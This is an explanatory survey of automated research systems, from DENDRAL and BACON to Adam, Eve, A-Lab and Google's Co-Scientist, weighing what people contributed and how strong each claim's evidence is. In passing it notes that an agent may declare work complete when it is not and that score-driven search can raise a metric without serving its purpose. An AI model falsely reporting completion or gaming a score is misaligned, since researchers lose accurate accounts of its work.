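# AI tools that automate parts of scientific research: what they do and how far they have come

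## What these tools do and how their claims can be tested

Automated research tools are programs that do parts of a scientist's work. Some propose hypotheses, some choose or run experiments, some analyse data, and a few take a study from a first idea to a finished paper. Attempts to build such tools are nearly as old as artificial intelligence. DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules, had its first prototype in 1965. Most current tools are built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code on request. An online catalogue, Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, lists 65 systems in fields from cancer biology to pure mathematics.

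### The stages of a study

The catalogue includes systems that take initiative in at least one of three stages: hypothesis, experimental design and analysis. Dividing research into more stages makes claims about these systems easier to judge, because a program that "does research" often does two or three stages and leaves the rest to people.

| Stage | In the rust study | Kind of tool that serves it |
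|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a cheap additive in the paint slow the rust? | Mostly people; language models can suggest questions |
| Hypothesis | Zinc phosphate will halve the loss of steel | Language models that draw on the literature; programs that list every candidate of a given kind |
| Experimental design | Five concentrations, four plates each, and four plates with plain paint | Programs that pick the next experiment from the results so far |
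| Execution | Paint the plates, soak them for a month, weigh them | Laboratory robots; for studies on a computer, programs that write and run code |
| Analysis | Is the difference in weight larger than chance would give? | Statistical programs, programs that look for numeric laws, language models that write analysis code |
| Writing | A paper with methods, figures and earlier work | Language models |
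| Checking | Someone rereads the analysis or repeats the trial | Proof assistants, test programs, language models that act as judges |

An end-to-end system covers every stage from idea to paper. The AI Scientist, from 2024, is an early example. Real studies are less orderly than the table. The chemist may find during the analysis that the question was a bad one and start again.

The sciences differ most in how experiments are carried out. In machine learning the experiment is itself a program, so software that can write code can also run the study. Testing paint on steel plates requires a person, or a robot built to handle the plates. Checking varies too. A proof assistant, such as Lean, conclusively verifies each step of a proof that someone has written as code. No comparable check exists for the paint trial. If the plates were greasy before the chemist painted them, neither a person nor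 a machine could tell from reading the paper.

### Agents, harnesses, loops and scores

A language model on its own only produces text. If asked which additives slow rust, it returns a list, but it cannot mix the paint.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. For example, it might have tools for searching the literature and running code. The model writes a search request, and a surrounding program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, perhaps for a calculation, and the cycle repeats until the model writes that the work is complete, which may not be true.

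The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A harness for the rust study might stop any calculation after an hour, keep a file of notes from one day to the next, and block changes to the raw measurements. Without the notes file, the same model might repeat an analysis that failed the day before. A test score therefore reflects the model and harness together. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a better harness can fix failures that seemed to be limits of the model.

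In a closed loop, a program uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. If the plates in the first batch rust least with 4% additive, the program might choose 3% and 5% for the second batch. A program that works through a fixed list of concentrations is not closed-loop, even if robots run the experiments. A self-driving laboratory is one in which an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out.

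An executable metric is a score that a program can compute for any proposed solution without human judgement. For example, a few lines of code can calculate the length of a delivery route from the order of its stops, so a search program can try a million routes overnight. But the score covers only what someone programmed it to measure, so a route that scores well may include a flight of steps that a delivery vehicle can't use.

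### DENDRAL and the Automated Mathematician

In the mid-1960s the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem he could use to study how hypotheses are made, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested one from chemistry. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into fragments and sorts them by mass, and the chemist has to work out the molecule from those masses. Lederberg had a practical reason to want this automated, since he was involved in NASA's plans to look for signs of life on Mars. *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference* (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969) describes the task as finding the most plausible structure for an organic molecule, given its mass spectrum.

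DENDRAL did this in three steps, called plan, generate and test (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, *DENDRAL*, 1993). The planner used chemists' rules to determine which groups of atoms the molecule must or must not contain. The generator listed, without duplicates, every arrangement of atoms that satisfied those constraints and the rules of chemical bonding. The tester predicted each candidate's spectrum and compared it with the measured one.

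Chemists could also run the generator alone. In one session that Lindsay and colleagues print, the user enters the formula C12H14O and nine further facts and assumptions, including that the molecule has no rings of three or four atoms. The program returns 47 possible molecules, and the chemist uses their own judgement to choose among them.

Experts from a leading mass spectrometry laboratory at Stanford supplied the rules, working with the programmers almost daily to get their knowledge into the program. DENDRAL's builders credit its success to this specific knowledge and to the choice of a narrow problem with a clear measure of success. They are judging their own work, but they also report that chemists outside the project used the program for their own research, which is better evidence than a demonstration.

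The Automated Mathematician, or AM, which Douglas Lenat built in the 1970s, had the much looser goal of finding interesting concepts in elementary mathematics. It started from about a hundred concepts, such as sets and equality, and 250 rules of thumb. The rules suggested small tasks, such as generalising a concept that had proved useful, and AM queued them by how promising they looked. Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour, including the natural numbers. It also conjectured, without proof, that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, a fact known as unique factorisation.

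This caused a stir, but, as Haase (1987) puts it in *Discovery Systems*, no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown trace AM's limit to its inability to find powerful new rules of thumb for the fields it opened up. They also came to think that the notation had mattered more than anyone had noticed. According to Haase, Lenat concluded from his next program, Eurisko, that a discovery program needs a notation whose form stays close to its meaning, so that a small change to a written definition gives another definition worth looking at. AM had such a notation for elementary mathematics, so some of its apparent creativity came from the language that a person had picked for it.

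### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley and colleagues developed from 1978, looked for numeric laws in tables of data. Its core is simple enough to run by hand. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give three rules:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
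- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it is always constant.

Each new ratio or product becomes another column in the table, and the rules apply to it in turn.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. With D in units of the Earth's distance and P in years, two planets give this table:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
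|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 11.86 | 0.438 | 2.280 | 0.9996 |

D and P rise together, so the first rule gives D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the second rule multiplies them to give D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again and gives their product, D³/P². For Jupiter, this is 140.608 divided by 140.660. The values for the two planets agree to within 0.04%, so the third rule gives a proposed law, that D³/P² is constant.

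Two planets are too few to establish Kepler's law, because the straight line P = 2.586D − 1.586 also fits both. For Saturn, at a distance of 9.54, the line predicts an orbit of 23.1 years and Kepler's law predicts 29.5. Saturn's orbit takes about 29.5 years.

People did a good deal of work before the rules were applied. They chose to compare distance (D) and period (P), left out the planets' brightness and size, and supplied clean numbers. They also wrote the rules to build ratios and products, which made it possible from the start to find a law made of powers of D and P.

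Heeffer makes all three points in *Models of Scientific Discovery*. The first version of BACON found Kepler's law from three invented planets, with distances 1, 4 and 9 and periods 1, 8 and 27, and its builders acknowledged that they had contrived the numbers to fit. The quadratic P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10 fits the same three planets exactly. A fourth planet at distance 16 would have distinguished the two formulas, since the quadratic gives a period of 69 and Kepler's law gives 64, but the program was given only three. Another version rediscovered the law for how light bends when it passes from air into water, under which the sines of two angles keep a constant ratio, but its builders had told it to look at the sines. Heeffer seems right that this gave the discovery away.

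His further charge, that the rules were set up to find Kepler's law, is weaker. Langley, in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, reports that one set of rules also recovered versions of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law, so they were not made for a single case. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planetary data without being told what the numbers represented. Four found Kepler's law, a fifth came close, and their search methods resembled BACON's, so BACON may well be a fair model of one step in a discovery. But that step was probably not the hard part, since four of the 14 managed it in a laboratory session, while Kepler had the observations for seventeen years before he found the law.

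BACON also had no closed loop. The user supplied the quantities and the values to try, and the program measured every combination. A successor called FAHRENHEIT, working in a simulated laboratory, also looked for the limits of the laws it found. It tested values in larger and larger steps until a law failed, then repeatedly halved the gap to locate the boundary. Later, a robot called Adam closed the loop with physical experiments, testing its own hypotheses about yeast genes.

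### Four questions to ask of a claim

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, people still supply automated research systems with a problem, a search space or dataset, an objective that a program can score, a stopping point, and corrections to the science along the way. This list suggests four questions for testing any claim of automation: who chose the problem, who built the search space, who or what checked the result, and how many attempts were discarded before it.

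The choice of test problem matters most when someone already knows the answer. The builders of a program meant to rediscover Kepler's law can keep adjusting it until it produces the law. They can't do this when the program has to identify a chemist's unknown molecule, because they have no known answer to compare its output with.

A search space is the set of answers a program can produce. It can be enormous and still contain only one kind of answer. DENDRAL's search space contained every arrangement of a given set of atoms, but the program could not report that the sample was contaminated.

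It matters how exact a check is and whether it is independent of what it checks. A proof assistant is exact, a laboratory measurement has some noise, and a reviewer's opinion has much more. DENDRAL's planner and tester both relied on the same partial theory of how molecules break, so a mistake in that theory could mislead the planner and then go undetected by the tester.

Builders rarely report how many attempts they discarded, and that number can change what a result means. Suppose a laboratory test lets a false hypothesis through one time in twenty. If a program submits a hundred false hypotheses, about five will pass, and the chance that at least one passes is above 99% (assuming the tests are independent). A report of only the best success would look the same whether the program had made one attempt or a hundred. The Scripps catalogue has this problem because it grades each system by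 the strongest validation that system has achieved. Exact checks are an exception because a proof that passes is valid no matter how many others failed, though the failed attempts still cost money.

The date of a test also matters, especially when a tool fails. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence about one model at one time, because later models may succeed, while a success remains evidence that the ability exists. That seems right, provided the ability is described no more broadly than the test allows. BACON's success with Kepler's law, for example, still shows that it could find simple formulas in clean tables.

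### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence about these tools has a main weakness. Laboratory demonstrations show that something can happen, but seldom how often it does. In tests of machine-made hypotheses, people usually choose which ones to test. When a tool searches for results that score well, it can find ones that raise the score without serving its purpose. Studies of automatic judges often measure agreement with human graders, who make mistakes themselves. Peer reviewers miss errors and disagree with one another. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, tend to cover work that is easy to score, and their answers can leak into a model's training data. Controlled comparisons with people are expensive, so they tend to be small and soon out of date. Records of use measure activity more easily than value, and often come from the companies that sell the tools. Surveys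 collect people's impressions, including poor estimates of their own time. Theoretical models can be used to estimate the overall effect of partial automation, but their assumptions have to come from the other kinds of evidence.

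## Machines that derive hypotheses from experiments and choose the next one

### Equations from recordings of pendulums

BACON worked from tables that people had cleaned up, and it could build laws only from ratios and products. Three decades later, Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, gave recordings of moving objects to a program that could build many more kinds of formula. The objects were carts on springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first and the motion can become chaotic.

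Symbolic regression searches for both the form of an equation and the numbers in it. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the program finds the numbers. A symbolic regression program starts with random formulas made from constants, measured quantities and operations such as addition and sine. It scores each formula against the data, drops the poor ones, makes new ones by recombining and altering the rest, and repeats.

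Scoring the formulas is the hard part. Schmidt and Lipson were mainly looking for conserved quantities such as energy, which stay constant throughout the motion. But infinitely many formulas are constant for trivial reasons, such as sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1 for every x. So the two researchers required a formula to predict how the measured quantities change relative to each other.

For a cart on a spring, x² + v² stays constant in suitable units, where x is position and v is velocity. When x is 3 and v is 4, the recording shows x rising by 0.04 and v falling by 0.03 over the next hundredth of a second, so the change in x divided by the change in v is −4/3. For x² + v² to stay constant, small changes must satisfy 6Δx + 8Δv = 0, which also gives −4/3, so the formula passes. The formula x² + 2v² gives −8/3 and fails. The trivial formula sin²x + cos²x gives no ratio because it stays constant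 however x changes.

Given positions and velocities, the program found energy laws for each system. Given only the positions of the pendulum, it found the equation of a circle, the path the pendulum follows. On 32 processor cores, the search took a few minutes for the simplest system and 30 hours or more for the double pendulum. Starting the double pendulum search with terms from the laws of simpler systems cut the time to seven or eight hours.

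People still made several of the important choices. The variables they supplied largely determined what kind of law the program would find. They also chose the recordings, which affected the result. From fast, chaotic swings alone, the program produced conservation of angular momentum, which is only approximately true for a double pendulum. It found the exact energy law after Schmidt and Lipson added recordings of slow swings. Each search returned about ten equations of different lengths, and a person picked one. That last choice may be easy to automate, since the right equation was always at the point where a small increase in length brought a large jump in accuracy.

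Schmidt and Lipson also claimed that the program had no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, dispute this, and they found an error in the published scoring formula for systems with more than one moving part. Write r for the measured ratio of changes between two variables x and y, and f_x and f_y for how quickly a candidate formula f changes with each. The published score compares r with this fraction:

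(f_y + r·f_x) / (f_x + f_y/r)

The denominator is the numerator divided by r, so the fraction always equals r and every candidate formula gets a perfect score, even a meaningless one. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the program must have used a different score, probably one based on the plain ratio f_y/f_x. When the two variables are the position and velocity of the same part, that score rewards formulas that obey a consequence of the standard equations of mechanics, so on this reading the physics was already built into the score.

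Schmidt wrote a rebuttal to an earlier version of the critique, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), but the algebra above is easy to check and it holds. The charge of built-in physics is stronger for the double pendulum, the most impressive result, than for a single cart, where the corrected score only requires that a quantity stay constant.

### A robot that tests what yeast genes do

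Schmidt and Lipson's program could only analyze the data it was given. When it derived the wrong law from the recordings of chaotic motion, a person had to think of adding recordings of slow swings. The Robot Scientist project, led by Ross King, automated this kind of decision for experiments on yeast.

Yeast cells depend on chains of chemical reactions that turn one compound into another. Each reaction needs an enzyme, and genes carry the instructions for making enzymes. Biologists can learn which reaction a gene is needed for by deleting the gene and seeing what the cell can no longer make.

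*Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project* (Craven, 2009) gives an example of deriving a hypothesis from experiments. Yeast without the gene YPR060C does not grow on a basic medium. Adding chorismate does not help, but adding prephenate, the next compound in the metabolic pathway, does. So the missing enzyme is probably the one that turns chorismate into prephenate.

The robot made such inferences with a logical model, a set of statements about which reactions occur and what each one consumes and produces. To get a prediction from a hypothesis about a deleted gene, the program removed the corresponding reaction from the model and checked whether the cell could still make everything it needed from a given growth medium. If it could, the hypothesis predicted growth. The robot then grew the yeast, and the program discarded the hypotheses that had predicted the wrong result.

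The project first tried this on a problem with a known answer, the pathway that makes the aromatic amino acids. In Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight yeast strains, each with one gene deleted, and nine compounds to add singly or in pairs. That made 45 media for each strain and 360 possible experiments. Running them all would have taken more than 180 days, and the most expensive compound cost over 900 times as much as the cheapest.

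### Choosing an experiment by information and cost

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. Finding the right one takes 2 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two tests are available, and both give reliable results:

| Test | How it splits the four hypotheses | Cost | Information | Information per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
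| A | 2 and 2 | 10 | 1 bit | 0.10 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.81 bits | 0.16 |

Test A always leaves two hypotheses, so it yields 1 bit of information. Test B has a one in four chance of leaving one hypothesis, which yields 2 bits, and a three in four chance of leaving three, which yields 0.415 bits, so its average is 0.81 bits. Test B yields less information on average than test A but costs half as much, so it gives more information for the money.

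However, information per unit of cost does not include the cost of later tests. Suppose that each later test costs 12 and can split the remaining hypotheses in any way. After A, one more test is enough, so the total is 22. After B, there is a three in four chance that three hypotheses remain, and separating them takes 5/3 tests on average. The expected total is 5 + ¾ × 5/3 × 12, or 20, so B is still the better start. If each later test costs 40, the expected totals are 50 for A and 55 for B, so A's even split is worth its higher initial cost.

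The 2004 robot tried to minimise this expected total. According to Craven, finding the best sequence of tests exactly would take far too much computation, so the program used an estimate. For each possible test, it added the cost of that test to the likely cost of the tests it would still need afterwards. To calculate that likely cost, it estimated from the probabilities how many more tests it would need and multiplied that number by the average price of the tests still available.

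King, Whelan and colleagues report in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) that this strategy cost a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The first comparison is more useful. The second overstates the robot's advantage, because the most expensive compound appears in nine of the 45 media, so a random choice includes it one time in five.

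They also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. The best of them needed about as many rounds of experiments as the robot to reach a given accuracy. The robot did well, but the problem was small, and people had already written the possible answers into the model. *Active learning of digenic functions with boolean matrix logic programming* (2024) applies the approach to a much larger metabolic model.

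### Adam's search for missing genes

The 2004 robot was only partly automatic. Its successor, Adam, needed a technician only to add supplies and remove waste. Adam first repeated the 2004 experiments, with slightly better results. It then looked for the genes that encode the enzymes for certain reactions in yeast. Biologists knew that these reactions take place but did not know which genes were responsible.

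A purely logical search for hypotheses was too slow for a model of the whole metabolism, which covers about 1,200 genes and 800 compounds. The supplement to the 2009 results, *Supporting Online Material*, gives the procedure that Adam used:

1. List the reactions in the model that have no known gene.
2. Keep those whose loss should affect growth.
3. Look up the class of enzyme that each reaction needs.
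4. Find genes for that class of enzyme in other organisms.
5. Search the yeast genome for similar genes.
6. Propose that these genes encode the missing enzyme.

For example, Adam's database held only one gene for an enzyme in the pathway that makes lysine, and that gene came from the rat. Three yeast genes resembled it, so Adam generated three hypotheses.

To test a gene here, Adam used whatever compounds it had in stock that lie within two reactions of the missing enzyme, instead of applying the cost rule. It then grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the compound, using 24 wells of a 96-well plate for each of the four combinations. If the hypothesis is right, adding the compound should change the growth of the two strains differently. Adam relied on statistics to detect these differences, which are usually small because biologists had already found most of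 the genes whose loss has an obvious effect.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 18 passed the statistical test at the 5% level. Five of these already had good evidence in the scientific literature that was missing from Adam's database, so they were an unplanned check that the method works rather than discoveries. Another was probably a mistake. Adam's builders reported the remaining 12 as new results.

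Adam was probably wrong about the gene BCY1. All 11 compounds it tried affected the strain without BCY1 in the way its hypothesis predicted. But BCY1 is known to help control other enzymes, which may explain the effect. Adam's model contained no control mechanisms, so the program could not have produced that explanation, however many growth tests it ran.

Researchers tested Adam's conclusions more directly by purifying the proteins from the three genes in the lysine example, and all three showed the predicted activity. One of these genes was already labelled correctly in a public database, so the direct tests support two of the 12 new results. The other ten are supported only by growth curves, which are weaker evidence because a gene can affect growth in more than one way, as with BCY1.

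*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. That seems fair, but the knowledge was narrow. Every hypothesis was that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme, and people had built the model, the database and the test.

### Eve and the search for drugs

King's next robot, Eve, looks for drugs. The usual method tests every compound in a large collection, which is slow and doesn't use early results to guide later tests. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*) designed Eve to test a random part of the collection, retest the promising compounds, and then use the results to choose what to test next.

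For this last stage, Eve fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, with a margin of error. Eve favours compounds with a high predicted activity, but also those with a wide margin of error. Suppose the model predicts an activity of 60 for one compound, give or take 5, and 50 for another, give or take 30. The second may be much more active, and testing it will improve the model more. Eve picks 64 compounds at a time. It can't make new compounds, so it chooses from those already on its shelves.

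The tests use modified yeast. All cells need an enzyme called DHFR. For the malaria tests, Williams and colleagues replaced yeast's own DHFR with the version from the parasite *Plasmodium vivax* in one strain, a drug-resistant parasite version in another, and the human version in a third. A promising compound slows the growth of the two strains with parasite DHFR but not the strain with human DHFR. Each test took about one person-month to develop and cost around $15,000.

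Eve screened about 14,400 varied compounds and about 1,600 approved drugs against enzymes from several parasites. Its best-known result is that TNP-470, a compound others had investigated as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits the malaria parasite's DHFR enzyme. In a follow-up test, the parasite's enzyme was a thousand times more sensitive to TNP-470 than the human version.

This result is often cited as evidence of Eve's intelligence, but it came from Eve's ordinary screening and retesting, without the stage in which the program chooses compounds. It is good evidence for the yeast tests. The claim that choosing compounds saves money rests mainly on an economic model, which is weaker evidence than a trial comparing Eve with a conventional screen on the same collection would be.

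### The Chalmers system

King's group has since added a language model. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that runs its yeast cultures on Eve. The system starts from a database of about 60,000 facts, such as which yeast strains tolerate which chemicals.

The system finds patterns in these facts by inductive logic programming, which searches for general rules that cover many recorded cases. The search produced 735 rules, including one that identifies strains that tolerate lithium poorly. A statistical model then linked the rules to earlier measurements of the amino acids inside yeast cells. It showed, for example, that strains sensitive to lithium tend to contain less arginine, which suggests that adding arginine would protect yeast from lithium. In total, the system produced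 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids.

The system first uses its language model, GPT-4o, at this point. The model explains the hypothesis and drafts several plans for testing it with the laboratory's equipment. A second agent picks the best plan, and a third turns it into a machine-readable file. If the file fails an automatic check, the agent rewrites it, up to three times. Other programs then lay out the plates and direct the robots, and standard statistics determine whether the result fits the hypothesis.

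Brunnsåker and colleagues kept the hypotheses in logical form because language models are unreliable with formal rules and their claims are hard to trace, whereas a logical rule can always be traced to the facts it covers. In trials with hypotheses that combined several conditions, the language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. The language model was useful because it can turn an abstract rule into a practical plan without anyone writing code for each case. Fixed rules could have done some of this work, but would have taken longer to develop.

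The group tested nine hypotheses involving five standard amino acids and a related compound, aminoadipate. Each experiment included a control compound to check that a similar compound would not have the same effect.

| Added compound | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher, but not specific |
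| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower, but not specific |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

Three of the nine predictions came out right and were specific to the added compound. The compound also built up inside the cells, as the hypothesis required, in only one of these three cases, that of arginine and caffeine. In the other two, something else may be causing the effect. The lysine prediction failed, but the result is interesting because the protection was strong and specific, in the opposite direction from the prediction.

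Three out of nine is a modest score, and it's hard to say whether it is better than chance. If resistance were equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same, guessing would also get about three right. The group did not compare the system's hypotheses with ones chosen at random or by a biologist, so the experiments show that the system can produce effects worth following up, but not that it is good at choosing hypotheses.

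The aminoadipate experiment is the one in which the system used the results of one experiment to choose the next. A statistical program used data from an earlier experiment with formic acid to rank the compounds inside the cells by how well they predicted growth. The system then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, but the combined effect is harder to interpret because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic on their own. The last row of the table needed no new experiment because the database already held the control data from the aminoadipate test.

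People did less here than in most laboratories. They prepared stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates between machines, carried files between computers that weren't on the same network, and checked each plan for safety. They had also chosen the organism, the form of the hypotheses and the available compounds. The university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), quotes King as saying that human scientists remain essential for setting research priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results, a more cautious view than the title suggests.

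### Self-driving laboratories in chemistry and protein production

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, today's self-driving laboratories descend mainly from Eve, because Eve put more weight on finding good compounds efficiently than on explaining anything. A successful run shows only that the loop works within the search space people prepared for it, because every experiment stays inside that space.

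*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes solid materials by mixing and heating powders. Its targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Programs trained on the literature proposed recipes, robots carried them out, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. When a recipe failed, another program used what had formed to propose a better one. The paper reports that A-Lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days.

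Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the claimed products and concluded that none was a new material. The automatic X-ray analysis was unreliable, and the predictions assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal. In real materials, different elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues think that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

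Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. This is a reasonable defence of the robotics and the search for recipes, but not of the claim of new materials, which depends on knowing what the robots made. The weakness is similar to DENDRAL's. The program that chose the targets and the one that checked the products both worked from ordered structures, so running the loop for longer would not have exposed the error.

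A loop is more reliable when the result is easy to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment on cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the machinery of cells to make proteins without living cells. The reaction uses many ingredients, and their proportions affect both the yield and the price. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed batches of mixtures, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch.

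After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the companies reported a 40% lower cost per gram of protein than with the previous best method. The amount of protein can be measured directly, which leaves little room for the kind of error that affected A-Lab. It is less clear how much GPT-5 contributed. A much simpler program might also have found large savings with that many tests, and the only way to know is to give one the same ingredients and number of tests. The saving was also for a single protein, which is unusually easy to measure because it glows, and other proteins may need different mixtures.

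## Hypotheses from language models, tested in the laboratory by people

The robot Adam could only propose that a certain gene encodes a certain enzyme, because people had built no other kind of hypothesis into it. A language model can propose hypotheses about almost anything in the scientific literature, so the problem becomes choosing which ones are worth testing in the laboratory. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two systems that do part of this choosing, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit organisation FutureHouse. People carried out the experiments for both systems.

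### How Co-Scientist generates and ranks hypotheses

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models but have different instructions. A scientist writes the research goal in ordinary language and can add constraints, such as a list of permitted drugs. A supervisor agent then assigns the work:

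1. **Generation.** One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
2. **Critique.** Another reviews them. A quick review discards obviously flawed ideas, and the rest get a full review with a literature search. A deeper review breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.
3. **Comparison.** A ranking agent takes two hypotheses and decides which is better. For top-ranked hypotheses it simulates a debate of several turns, and for the others it makes a single comparison.
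4. **Revision.** Another agent combines, simplifies or repairs the leading hypotheses. The originals stay in the contest, so a revised version has to win its own matches.
5. **Feedback.** The last agent summarises the faults that keep coming up and adds this summary to the other agents' instructions.

The cycle repeats many times, and the scientist receives a ranked list at the end.

The ranking uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard Elo system, a player A with rating R_A has this expected score against a player B with rating R_B:

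E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Every new hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts with a rating of 1200. If a hypothesis that has risen to 1300 is matched against one at 1200, the exponent is −0.25 and the formula gives the higher-rated one an expected score of 0.64, or a 64% chance of winning. After a match, each rating changes by K × (result − expected score), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 32, a common choice in chess, the hypothesis at 1300 would gain about 12 points for a win and lose about 20 for a loss.

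Co-Scientist's ratings are based on a language model's judgments of which hypothesis is better, whereas chess ratings are based on games with a definite winner. A high rating therefore predicts that the model will favour a hypothesis, which may still be false. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise two results that depend on this kind of rating. Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system used more computing time. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its hypotheses also came to be rated above the experts' own best guesses. Because the agents receive feedback on what lost earlier debates, it is unclear whether later hypotheses are better science or only better suited to the model that judges them.

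Some of the paper's smaller tests compare the agents' judgement with known answers. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the reviewing agent reached an AUC of 0.651, meaning that it would score a correct answer above an incorrect one about 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Newer models would probably do better. Literature search helped the agent recognise ideas that were already in print, lowering their average novelty score from 6.14 out of 10 to 2.38.

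Experts also ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system had written which output. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the win was narrow, since random ranking would give each of the four systems an average of 2.5. The paper calls for larger studies.

### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

The laboratory tests are better evidence than the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked proposals, mainly by how each drug was likely to act on the disease. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in culture, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

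Binimetinib worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia lines. It took much higher concentrations to have the same effect on the control, a line of non-leukaemic blood cells called TK6. However, doctors had already tried binimetinib in patients with relapsed leukaemia, with limited benefit. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to patients who had not yet been treated, but a test on cell lines can't show whether the drug would work differently in them.

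For a harder test, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Gottweis and colleagues describe these proposals as made without oversight, although experts again chose the three to test. One of them, KIRA6, was active. The table gives the concentration that cut cell viability by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
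|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

The paper stresses the 18-fold difference in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the control cells. But KIRA6 harmed NOMO-1 and the control cells at nearly the same concentration, and it harmed the control cells at lower concentrations than it did HL-60 or MOLM-13. The result is therefore promising for only one of the four leukaemia lines. The idea was also only partly new, as Co-Scientist's own review noted, because others had already studied KIRA6's target protein in this disease.

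The evidence against the two drugs that failed, nanvuranlat and leflunomide, is limited, because the main text reports their weak effect only in MOLM-13, the cell line in which KIRA6 was least effective.

Gottweis and colleagues also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, meaning a combined effect larger than the drugs' separate effects would predict. If one drug stops 40% of cells and another stops 50%, and they act independently, together they should stop 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. Anything above that counts as synergy by this measure. The combinations were mostly synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, but the results in KG-1a cells were mixed, and some drugs weakened each other's effects.

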